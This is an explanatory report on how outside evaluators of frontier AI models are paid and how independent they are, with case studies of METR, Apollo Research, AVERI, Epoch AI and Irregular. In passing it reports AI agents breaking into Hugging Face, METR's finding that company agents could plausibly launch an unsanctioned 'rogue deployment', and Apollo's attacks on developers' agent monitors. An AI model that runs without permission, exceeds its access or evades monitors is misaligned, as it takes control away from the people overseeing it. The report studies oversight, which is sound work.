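# Paid and unpaid evaluations of frontier AI models by outside testers

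## Who tests frontier AI models, and how the work is paid for

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its time. Only a few companies train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before release, these developers test their own models for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks without a human operator. Since 2023 they have also let outsiders do part of the testing. An outside tester (also called a "third-party evaluator" or "assessor") is an organization that assesses a developer's models or safety practices and is not owned by that developer. Outside testers include nonprofits, businesses and government-run organizations.

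Most readers learn the results of outside tests from a system card, the document that a developer publishes with a new model to report its safety tests. If a system card reports that an outside group found no dangerous ability, that is supposed to carry more weight than the developer's own word, but how much more depends on the terms on which the group worked. The developer may have paid for the work. Even if it didn't, it gave the testers access to the model and often had a say in what they could publish. These are separate kinds of influence, but people who argue about "independent" testing tend to treat them as one.

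### The course of an engagement

An engagement is one agreed piece of testing, with its own access, scope, dates and publication terms. It starts with a contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from the company's agreements and explains that testers sign non-disclosure agreements so that OpenAI can share confidential information with them.

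The developer and the tester also agree on what the tester will do. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a guide from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes several possible jobs. The tester can check the developer's own work, for instance by rerunning a test on which the model scored just below a danger threshold. It can test the model with methods it chooses itself. Or it can lend expertise, as when biosecurity specialists design a test for the developer's internal use. The Forum notes that lending expertise is less about judging safety claims, so a fee for it should worry readers less than a fee for judging those claims.

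Outside assessors sometimes review a developer's tests instead of running their own. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, it trained the model toward harmful uses to see how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Few organizations outside the big developers have the infrastructure to repeat such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to critique its methods and results over several weeks. It adopted some of their recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others.

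Once the contract is in place, the developer gives the tester access to a version of the model. A released model refuses many dangerous requests, and testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do if someone got around the safeguard. Testers therefore often ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has trained to answer any request. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the British government's AI Security Institute also asks to switch safeguards on and off, to fine-tune the model (train it further on examples the testers choose) and to talk regularly with the developer's employees who know the model best.

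Testers can get less access than this. OpenAI answered a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, about the testing of its o3 model. Some testers had a version without safety training or filters, but OpenAI did not report letting anyone fine-tune the model or inspect its internal workings. The longest unbroken access any tester had was between two and three weeks.

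The AI Security Institute sorts its tests into tiers by effort. The lightest tier consists of automated tests, which take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and report the results. If something looks worrying, specialists spend another week or two trying to draw more out of the model by hand. The heaviest tier can include full red teaming, in which experts probe the model and its safeguards, and studies of whether people do a task better with the model than with existing tools such as internet search. This tier can take several weeks. To save time, the institute designs its experiments and drafts the report of results before it receives the model.

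The tester then writes up its findings, and the developer reviews them. According to OpenAI's contract excerpts, a tester may use its work for research and academic publication only with the company's prior written approval. An unreleased model's outputs, and anything the tester produces with them, count as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says it reviews the findings to protect confidentiality and ensure factual accuracy.

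The developer may publish a summary or excerpt of the results in the model's system card, and the tester may publish a longer report of its own. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it has the final say over the content in its system cards. Testers who evaluate a model independently after its release can publish without OpenAI's approval, but by then OpenAI has already decided to release it.

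### What each side gains

Developers use outside tests partly to avoid fooling themselves about their models. Outside testing also gives them access to specialists they would otherwise have to keep on staff for every possible risk. It can add credibility too, but adds little unless the tester could plausibly have reported unfavorable results.

The tester gets an early look at a model, material for its research and, if it charges, an income. Governments get advance notice of what AI systems can do. The public gets a check on claims it cannot test itself.

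Outside testing has limits, whoever pays for it. The AI Security Institute considered the science of evaluation too young to certify that a system is safe. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the field still lacked a standard for what a rigorous audit involves.

### Money, free access and independence

Developers can support a tester with money or in kind, which usually means free use of the model. Developers normally charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and a thorough evaluation can use a great many tokens.

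Organizations disagree on whether free tokens count as payment. OpenAI lists credits for using its models as a form of compensation, alongside direct payment. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, defines funding as money only in its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, last updated in November 2026. It treats computing credits separately and promises to disclose them in any research that used them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), also a nonprofit, says it has accepted no funding from AI companies but makes use of "significant free tokens".

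Both descriptions are defensible. When a tester uses free tokens to evaluate the donor's own model, they cover a cost without leaving the tester any richer. Free access for other purposes is more of a benefit. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several developers give METR ongoing free access for research even when it is not carrying out a particular evaluation. A tester with this kind of access could lose it if its relationship with the developer worsened. Testers also face access dependence, meaning that they need the developer's permission to see a model before release, even if they pay full price for every token.

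Accountants have long distinguished independence in fact from independence in appearance. A tester is independent in fact if nothing improper influences its judgment, and in appearance if a reasonable outsider who knew the circumstances would believe that nothing did. Outsiders cannot observe a tester's judgment directly, so in practice they have to rely on the circumstances, of which a fee is only one.

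METR was criticized in 2026 over an investigator's personal tie to OpenAI, although METR had taken no money from the company. It had investigated how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reported that one of the lead outside investigators was married to Paul Christiano, who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that Christiano joined after the investigation had ended, and Curi reported no sign that the marriage affected the findings. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit, which suggests that such ties will recur.

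### Who pays under each arrangement

In the most familiar arrangement, the developer pays the tester a fee for the work. Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme (covertly pursue aims their developers did not intend), generally asks for a fair market rate, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). Accenture, a much larger consultancy, entered the field in September 2026, when Anthropic announced that Accenture would evaluate Anthropic's models from inside Anthropic. Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) that Anthropic is paying for the evaluation but says pooled or government funding would be better.

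Unlike a fee for service, a contingent fee depends on what the tester finds. OpenAI and Apollo both rule out contingent fees, as does the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. The remaining dispute is about ordinary flat fees, particularly the repeat-business incentive to please a client in order to be hired again.

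Other testers refuse payment. OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline, depending on their philosophy. METR is the best-known tester that refuses payment, and it is funded mainly by donations. Transluce's policy allows paid evaluations, but it had carried out none as of November 2026.

A developer can also pay outsiders to create a benchmark rather than to run a test. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring method, and anyone who has it can run it, including the company that commissioned it. The standard example is FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI produced with OpenAI's money. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe that developing an evaluation can be hard to separate from conducting one. They group evaluation development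 by who does it: governments, government contractors, third parties funded by grants, or AI companies themselves. A commissioned benchmark doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups, because outsiders write the problems and the company being tested pays for them.

In joint research, the tester and the developer study a question together and share authorship of the results. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo and OpenAI together stress-tested training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and studied how models behave when they realize they are being evaluated. Such work can go deeper than a short test before release, but its results are joint findings rather than an outsider's check on the developer.

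Public money pays for government testing. Britain set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken part since 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

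Neither government body mentions a fee paid to or by developers when describing this work. Both can do things that private testers mostly cannot, such as draw on government knowledge of national security threats. CAISI's agreements also provide for testing in classified environments, and developers often give it models with safeguards reduced or removed.

Government testers have no client to keep happy, but they still depend on developers for access, since American developers take part voluntarily. Governments also have their own interests. The Commerce Department has made CAISI the industry's main point of contact within the US government, and the agreements are also meant to inform officials about international competition in AI. Private testers can receive public money too. The AI Security Institute, for example, helps fund METR.

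### The 2023 pilots

Outside testing began informally. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave early versions to ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center that later became METR. The team looked for signs that the model could act autonomously in dangerous ways. It could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was better at some of the relevant skills. OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that a reliable judgment would need further experiments without those limits. ARC Evals ran a similar pilot with Anthropic's Claude.

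Many people mistook these exercises for audits. By the end of May 2024, METR had posted a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, saying that it "should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude." METR described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. The team worked under non-disclosure agreements and had no right or duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody formally expected the results to influence the decision to release the models, and the team lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

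Engagements have since become more formal and, in a few cases, much deeper. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access comparable to an employee's. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

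METR took no payment for the pilots, only computing credits and access, and its reasons for rejecting the word "audit" had nothing to do with a fee. Someone who asked only about money would have found little wrong with the pilots. Judging an engagement requires knowing who pays the tester, who grants access to the model, and who controls what the tester may publish.

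## Testers that refuse developers' money

METR takes free tokens from AI companies but no money. It also says it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees." METR states this as a standing rule, but describes its refusal of company money only as its practice so far.

The words "at the direction of" extend the restriction to indirect donations. Wealthy people often give through a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity that pays out grants on the donor's recommendation. Legally the charity makes the gift, but METR would have to turn it down if an OpenAI employee had directed it.

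METR used to be less strict. In a fundraising post, Barnes wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping employees' gifts below half of METR's funding. The post appears to date from 2025, because a reply places METR's Audacious Project grant in the previous year, and METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) dates that grant to October 2024.

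The older rule left a sizable gap because employees of AI companies often own stock in them, so a donor could have had a personal stake in the company METR was assessing. If METR had drawn 40% of its income from such donors, it would also have had trouble surviving a report that angered them. The stricter rule has a drawback, since some employees give because they want their own employer to face more scrutiny.

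### What replaces the fees

METR's donors include several pooled philanthropic funds and foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation. Individuals also donate, some of them from the trading firm Jane Street. METR's first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative housed at TED. The project raised about $38 million for a collaboration between METR and the research organization RAND, and about $17 million of that went to METR.

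METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI models. It advises the office on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems. METR therefore charges for some of its work, but this client is not a company whose models it assesses.

According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, more than four times its share of the Audacious money. METR plans to spend the new money on projects including risk assessments, investigations of AI incidents and tests of the systems companies use to monitor their AI agents.

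METR's *Progress Report* (2026), written for donors, describes what their money paid for between March and June. The largest item was the *Frontier Risk Report*, for which METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with nonpublic information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

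METR needed the cooperation of all four companies, and it still published a finding that was unflattering to them. That is decent evidence that a tester funded by donations can get deep access and report unwelcome results. It doesn't show whether a paid tester with the same access would have written a milder report.

### How METR judges its own conflicts

METR promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose any that remain in the relevant report. Its staff judge how serious a conflict is with a thought experiment from the policy, which *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes. They write down the full details of any potential conflict among the people working on a risk assessment, and what those people contributed. Then they imagine publishing all of it and ask whether "a reasonable person not affiliated with METR" would trust the assessment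 materially less.

This is a test of independence in appearance, so an assessment can fail it even if everyone involved behaved impeccably. A conflict of interest matters more in someone who wrote the conclusions than in someone who fixed a piece of software, because the test takes account of what each person did.

The weakness is that METR's own staff have to judge what an outsider would think. People who work in a small field get used to its friendships, marriages and former employers, and may misjudge how these look to a stranger. The marriage that drew criticism to METR's Hugging Face investigation was one such tie.

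Barnes applied a similar standard to her own finances. She used to work at OpenAI and held stock in it. In an online comment, she said she had sold all of it to minimize "real or perceived" conflicts with METR's work. She would have sold sooner, but she had only occasional opportunities to sell. In the meantime, she had made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of the stock.

### AVERI's unpaid audit for Google DeepMind

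The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) also refuses developers' money, though its policy differs. Miles Brundage, who had spent seven years at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit in January 2026 to promote outside audits of AI companies and develop standards for those audits. According to the research digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*, AVERI takes no cash from frontier AI companies or their executives. However, it accepts credits for using models from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

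Employees below executive level may donate. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* that AVERI had received gifts from current and former employees of frontier companies. AVERI's position on such gifts is roughly the same as METR's in 2025. Brundage sees these donors as insiders who "would love to see more accountability".

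At the launch, Brundage told Kahn that AVERI was not interested in conducting audits itself. By August it had conducted one, of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When someone asked on X whether Google DeepMind had paid for the work, Brundage replied that AVERI "didn't take any compensation". Google DeepMind's account of the project, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), does not mention payment.

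The pilot addressed a problem separate from funding. Outside testers normally send their questions to a model through the developer's servers, so the developer could read the questions and train later models to do well on them. A tester could avoid this by running the model on its own machines, but developers almost never share a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

AVERI and Google used a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. Both approved the code it would run, and the hardware produced evidence that it was running that code. AVERI's encrypted questions and the weights of Google's model were then loaded into the enclave. The questions came from an unused reserve set belonging to MLCommons, a consortium that builds AI benchmarks. Only AVERI could decrypt the model's answers, which it then graded.

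AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent. It knew and accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, and Google's own services signed and checked the evidence from the hardware. The stakes were also low. Flash-Lite was the cheapest model in its family and had been on general release since July 2025, so the result could not affect the decision to release it.

AVERI sent its findings to Google in a confidential report, and the partners published the method but no safety score. Readers therefore can't learn from the audit how safe the model is, even though no fee could have influenced the findings.

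### The case for refusing fees

The argument against charging developers is that a tester paid by a developer will want to be hired again. This can bias the tester's judgment, and readers of its report can't tell whether it has. METR appeals to the same idea in *Why donate?*, where it says that support from a wide range of independent donors keeps its evaluations "independent and trustworthy".

Paid and unpaid testers both have reason to want a developer to work with them again. Developers release new models often, and a paid tester that has hired staff to serve one client needs that client to return. An unpaid tester still depends on the developer for access. Barnes has written that companies' willingness to share access and information limited outside evaluation more than METR's own capacity or expertise did.

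She has also described what discourages researchers from publicly criticizing AI companies. She lists confidentiality agreements first. She also mentions researchers' wish to remain neutral experts rather than advocates, and the companies' informal power: a company can become less eager to collaborate with a critic or make life harder for the critic's colleagues. Companies can use confidentiality agreements and this informal power even with testers they have never paid.

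Even so, a tester that refuses fees has less to lose if a developer cuts off its access. If OpenAI did this to METR tomorrow, METR would lose a subject of study but could still pay its staff, whereas a tester funded by OpenAI's fees would also lose its income. Dependence on access therefore weakens the case for refusing fees but doesn't defeat it. It weakens the case most for a tester that also relies on free model access for the rest of its research.

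A tester that hopes a developer will hire it again can be biased without being dishonest. It has to decide when to stop looking for a problem and how prominently to report what it found, and the hope of future work can influence those decisions without anyone noticing. Testers funded by donors face a similar problem, because donors can also decline to renew their support. People who give money to study catastrophic risks from AI presumably take those risks seriously, and an alarming report may help the next fundraising appeal more than a dull one. A tester that depends on these donors could be tempted to exaggerate.

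Some donors also have commercial interests. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, a specialized insurer that could gain if audits became routine. Brundage told Kahn that the company values audits as a way to check compliance with the standards it is writing.

Even so, a donor's interest differs from a client's. The AI Underwriting Company may want more audits, but it has no obvious reason to care whether a particular Google model passes, while the model's developer cares a great deal. Having many donors also helps, since a tester then depends less on pleasing any one of them.

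### Ties that remain without a fee

Even if a tester refuses a developer's fee, a shared funder or a former employer could sway it without its noticing. In an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asked AI companies to rely on "meaningfully independent" evaluators. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who studies these relationships, responded in November 2026 by looking into who funds and staffs the Forum's members, and he based his objection on those ties.

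Bak-Coleman describes a loop in which billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities set up evaluators, and staff move freely among all three. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good and has put large sums into AI safety. One of his examples is Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, a funder linked to effective altruism. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member who was a founding adviser at Transluce.

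Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel about the same arrangement in the oil industry, with a friendly charity between BP and Shell and their inspectors. He expects defenders to answer that some donors have moved their AI investments into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares, as Barnes did. He replies that his complaint is about the structure, not anyone's conduct, and that the public's perception of independence matters as well as the reality. He then applies METR's test to the whole field, asking whether a reasonable outsider who knew all this wouldn't trust the assessments less.

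Bak-Coleman documents connections between testers and AI companies, but he doesn't identify a finding that those connections changed. Part of the pattern has an innocent cause, since few people can test frontier models and many of them learned how at the companies. His objection also doesn't support charging fees, because a tester that hires from OpenAI and also bills OpenAI has two ties to the company instead of one.

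He does undermine the assumption that a tester is independent if it takes no developer money. Published donor lists support his point on a small scale. Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup investor Y Combinator, has given to both METR and AVERI, and METR receives money from a Longview fund. These gifts aren't improper, but they mean that METR and AVERI aren't two entirely separate sources when they agree about something.

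### Who bears the cost

Even if a fee carries a risk that readers can't measure, that doesn't necessarily mean testers should work for free, because someone else then has to pay. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that does safety research and also consults for AI companies, says in *We are committed to transparency* that it charges for its services "to avoid subsidizing private actors" and offers discounts to nonprofits and public bodies. Apollo Research also holds that evaluators should receive fair compensation.

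The worry that unpaid testing subsidizes developers is reasonable. Frontier developers are among the richest private companies in the world, and testing a product before selling it is an ordinary business expense. When a charity pays for that testing, the developer saves money and the charity has less to spend on work that no company would fund.

How much this matters depends on who benefits. The *Frontier Risk Report* gave the public information about four companies that they were unlikely to publish unprompted, which is a sensible use of donors' money. AVERI's pilot is a mixed case because the public got a description of a new method, but only Google got the assessment of its model. The objection is strongest against a private test that only helps a developer prepare a release.

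Barnes wrote that METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, and that "skyrocketing" pay at those companies meant that fundraising limited its recruitment. METR now advertises base salaries competitive with those of the top AI companies. At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking to cover 14 staff and two years of operations. The full $13 million comes to roughly $460,000 per employee per year, including expenses other than salaries.

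METR's $71 million suggests that one well-known organization can meet such costs from donations. It is much less clear that donations could support a whole field, especially if every frontier developer needed regular, thorough audits. Whatever its funding policy, a tester that can't match the companies' pay may also have staff who hope to work for a developer one day, and so have a personal reason to stay on good terms with it.

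Brundage doesn't assume that donors can pay for everything. For auditing on a larger scale, he has suggested pooled funding from the industry, or a rule under which "auditees can pay but not select" their auditors. Under either arrangement, developers would fund the testing, but testers would have little reason to please them because developers couldn't choose whether to hire them again. He is most confident that the field needs some explicit policy. Without one, he expects it to drift toward weak standards and money from the audited companies, and he cites financial auditing as a warning.

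## Testers that charge the developers they assess

Apollo Research takes the opposite view from METR and asks for fair market value for its testing. In its November 2025 statement of norms, it ties this request to the hope that its field will model itself on larger, established industries. Fair market value usually means what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. Only a handful of companies buy this kind of testing and few organizations sell it, so there isn't much of a market to base a price on. In practice, the fee is probably whatever the two sides negotiate.

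Apollo presents charging as the best option for now. It expects to keep charging until the field reaches "an ideal state where other mechanisms may be promising", but it doesn't name those mechanisms.

Apollo sets itself four limits. It refuses work if the pay depends on the outcome. It takes no miscellaneous grants or investments from organizations it evaluates or expects to evaluate, so a developer can pay it only under a contract for particular work. Staff with a financial interest in a developer do not take part in evaluating that developer. Apollo also turns down work that would misrepresent its research or results.

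The limit on grants matters because a developer can enlarge or cancel a general grant at will, and nobody outside would know why, whereas a contract ties the money to a task. It is unclear whether free model access for general research, which METR accepts, would count as a grant under Apollo's rule.

None of Apollo's four limits removes the incentive to win repeat business. An employee who owns OpenAI stock can step aside from an evaluation of OpenAI, but stepping aside can't solve this problem, because everyone at Apollo draws a salary that depends partly on its clients. A cap on the share of income from any one developer would help, and METR once had a similar cap on gifts from AI companies' employees. Apollo's four limits don't include such a cap, although Apollo says it has published only some details of its internal policy.

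### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo had plenty of work at the end of 2024 but not enough dependable income. Apollo Research (2024) reported growing partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and new ones with Amazon and Microsoft. It was still looking for donors who would commit to recurring gifts of $1 million or more, and its leaders were spending much of their time on fundraising.

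At the time, Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, an established charity that lends a project its legal and tax status. In January 2026, Apollo announced that it was leaving its sponsor to become a public benefit corporation (Apollo Research, 2026). Such a company has shareholders and can make a profit, but its directors must also weigh a public benefit named in its charter. Apollo said that demand for its evaluations and research was growing quickly and would be hard to meet as a nonprofit. It also expected AI safety to become a large market and wanted to help shape it.

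Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued the point at more length in a personal post, *The case for AGI safety products*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can carry out long safety research projects by itself. He expected an organization could spend $10 million to $100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027. Donors might cover some of that, but he guessed that venture capitalists move faster. He compared the potential market to computer security, which he estimated to be 5% to 10% the size of the IT market.

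The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's seed round, an early sale of shares to investors. Apollo named nine other investors, among them Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. No frontier developer is on the list, which fits Apollo's rule against taking investment from companies it evaluates. But an investor could own shares in a developer, and the published rule doesn't cover that. Apollo raised the money to build products and said that philanthropy would continue to support its governance work and some of its research.

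Donors had paid for much of the intellectual property that the new company wanted to use, so Apollo hired an outside firm to value it, and the company bought it from the nonprofit at that price. Otherwise, the company's shareholders would have received the donor-funded work for free. Apollo hadn't decided the nonprofit's future in detail but said that its remaining funds would go toward the same mission.

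To protect that mission, Apollo reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors". They must be independent of the company and its funders, and they have a mandate to put the mission ahead of other considerations. The first is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress. The board had three seats at the time of the announcement, and mission directors would hold a third of the votes with either three or six seats. They could raise objections that would be awkward to ignore, but the other directors could overrule them in an ordinary majority vote. Apollo said it was working on further safeguards.

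Hobbhahn himself worries about companies "getting pulled sideways". In one of his examples, a company starts by selling safety evaluations to developers. The developers also want capability tests and environments for training their models, which bring in more money, so the company drifts toward making AI more capable without ever deciding to. At each step, he says, someone can argue that the extra income will help safety in the long run, and it's hard to tell when that is true. He counts himself among those at risk of this motivated reasoning.

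### Selling a monitor while testing other monitors

Apollo Research introduced its main product, Watcher, in February 2026 in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026). Watcher monitors coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. It is meant to catch agents when they delete data, deceive their users or exceed their instructions. Apollo says that Watcher's customers are multinational enterprises and fast-growing companies that build agents, and that Watcher processes trillions of tokens a month.

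Apollo also tests monitors that developers built for their own agents. Its *From Research to Product* summarizes two pilots from 2026. In one, Apollo attacked Anthropic's auto mode, which decides whether to allow or block a Claude Code agent's next action. In the other, it attacked the auto-review system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and then worked with OpenAI to mitigate the vulnerabilities it found.

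Selling a product alongside evaluations creates a further conflict of interest, because a developer that Apollo evaluates might also buy its software, Watcher. Apollo has not named a frontier developer as a customer, but it announced in January that it would give priority to companies at the frontier of building or using agents. If OpenAI became a customer, a harsh evaluation could cost Apollo a software contract as well as its next testing fee.

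Apollo's product could also give it a reason to judge a developer too harshly. A business that trusts the monitor built into Claude Code has less need for Watcher, so Apollo might gain from reporting that the built-in monitor is weak. Watcher should also sell better when buyers are worried about misbehaving agents. A tester's wish to please a client encourages leniency, but there's no reason to expect the two incentives to cancel out, and a reader can't measure either.

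If Apollo helps OpenAI repair a monitor and later tests the repaired version, it will partly be judging its own advice. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), participants in a workshop on AI risk modeling raised this problem and thought it obvious that an organization shouldn't provide services to developers and later audit them. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that evaluators avoid "significant commercial ties" to the developers they assess.

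In Apollo's defense, people who build monitors learn how monitors fail, and Hobbhahn argues that customers supply real-world data that a research group would struggle to get otherwise. Apollo also says it is keeping the product arm separate from research. But the separation doesn't extend to Apollo's leadership, since Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn both there and in a group called "Monitoring & Product". A recruitment post, *Apollo Research is hiring across Watcher product engineering*, also advertised product jobs alongside plans for more tests of developers' monitors.

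The conflict of interest is most direct when Apollo tests a product that competes with its own product, Watcher. It is weaker when Apollo tests whether a new model schemes, because Watcher doesn't compete with models. In either case, readers would learn a good deal if the evaluation stated whether the developer buys Watcher.

Apollo also advertises with endorsements from its clients. Its home page carries praise from Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. This gives Apollo a reason beyond fees to want its clients to stay satisfied.

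### Epoch AI's paying clients

Epoch AI, the research group that produced FrontierMath, is still a nonprofit funded mainly by donations. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists the amounts of most gifts of $70,000 or more. The largest donor by far is the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, whose listed grants since June 2022 total about $47.8 million. Almost half of that came from one grant in October 2026.

Epoch also works for clients, including four frontier developers. It evaluated models for xAI in 2025 and for Google DeepMind in 2025 and 2026, and ran a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024. All its listed work for OpenAI relates to FrontierMath. Other clients include the British government, the EU AI Office, investment firms and METR. METR hired Epoch in 2025 to build a software engineering benchmark, so METR's donors have helped fund an organization that also charges developers.

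Epoch aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that it doesn't "inadvertently" subsidize its partners. FAR.AI gives much the same reason for charging. Epoch puts any profit from this private work back into its mission, mainly to support its public research.

Charging enough to avoid a subsidy, however, somewhat strengthens the incentive to win repeat business. If Epoch charged only what the work cost, losing a client would leave it with less to do but no poorer, whereas losing a contract whose surplus pays for other research hurts that research too. Epoch can probably tolerate this because its donors give so much, but a tester without large donors would feel the incentive more strongly.

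Epoch's considerations in choosing a partner include whether the partner will make important decisions about AI, whether the work will deepen Epoch's own understanding, whether the results will be public, and whether Epoch will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. These are not absolute conditions. Epoch allows exceptions to publication, for example when it advises governments on sensitive topics. Its commitment to disclose research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry is firmer.

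Epoch also has a financial interest unrelated to its clients, because it invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks, within a diversified portfolio. The idea is that if AI advances quickly, the stocks will rise and Epoch will have more money when its work matters most. This is a reasonable hedge, but it gives Epoch a stake in the industry it measures. Apollo would recuse an employee who had a financial interest in a developer under evaluation. When the organization itself holds the interest, recusing an employee doesn't solve the problem, but the organization can disclose the holding, as Epoch does, or avoid shares in companies it assesses.

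### Irregular's business

Irregular, an Israeli company formerly known as Pattern Labs, is a conventional venture-backed business. It tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks and how well the models themselves withstand attacks. In 2025 it announced $80 million in funding led by the venture firms Sequoia and Redpoint. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* reported "millions in annual revenue already".

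Irregular works closely with the largest developers. It told Kovacs, in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*, that it was "working side by side" with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI cited Irregular's evaluations in the system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5. Irregular and Anthropic wrote a white paper on keeping data confidential when running AI models, and Google DeepMind researchers used Irregular's testing platform for a paper on AI cyberattacks. The company also works with the British government to vet the cyber abilities of frontier models.

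Working closely with a developer helps a tester learn about a model but makes the tester look less independent. Irregular builds defenses as well as testing for weaknesses. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, described the company as building tools to test advanced systems before release and creating the mitigations that will shape their use. A firm that designs a developer's safeguards and then tests them risks assessing its own work, as Apollo does when it helps to repair a monitor.

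Investors who put $80 million into Irregular, a company with a few million dollars in revenue, expect it to grow many times over, and frontier developers are among its natural customers. Losing one could hurt its valuation as well as its income. Irregular's funding announcement mentions no special board seats to counter that pressure.

Still, security testing suits paid work better than most evaluation does. A developer that hires someone to break its safeguards usually wants to learn of every weakness, because an attacker might otherwise find it first. A developer has less to gain from learning that its new model is dangerously good at hacking, since that could delay the release or require costly precautions. Irregular does both kinds of testing, and a fee is more worrying when it tests a model's hacking ability, particularly if the finding will appear in a system card.

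### The argument for charging

Supporters of fees can argue that developers should pay to have their own products tested, since unpaid testing subsidizes them. This is hard to dispute, but developers would also pay under either of Brundage's alternatives, a common industry fund or auditors that developers pay but don't choose.

A developer can also cover part of the cost without paying a fee. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week assessment inside OpenAI, begun in December 2026, for which OpenAI provides computing, equipment and a workspace but pays neither Transluce nor its staff. Transluce's donors still cover the salaries, so the subsidy that bothers FAR.AI and Epoch is smaller but remains. Until a common fund exists, a direct fee is the simplest way to make the developer cover the full cost. Apollo's claim that charging is right for now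 is therefore easier to defend than a claim that it is right in principle.

Another argument for fees is that they let testing grow. Apollo Research's trouble with fundraising in 2024 supports this. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) also observes that outside evaluators have faced serious shortages of money and capacity. Growth would also make testing more efficient. Apollo points out that an outside group can gather specialists on scheming in one place and spread their work across several developers. It adds that this is only worthwhile if outside testing becomes normal and doesn't depend on one cooperative company.

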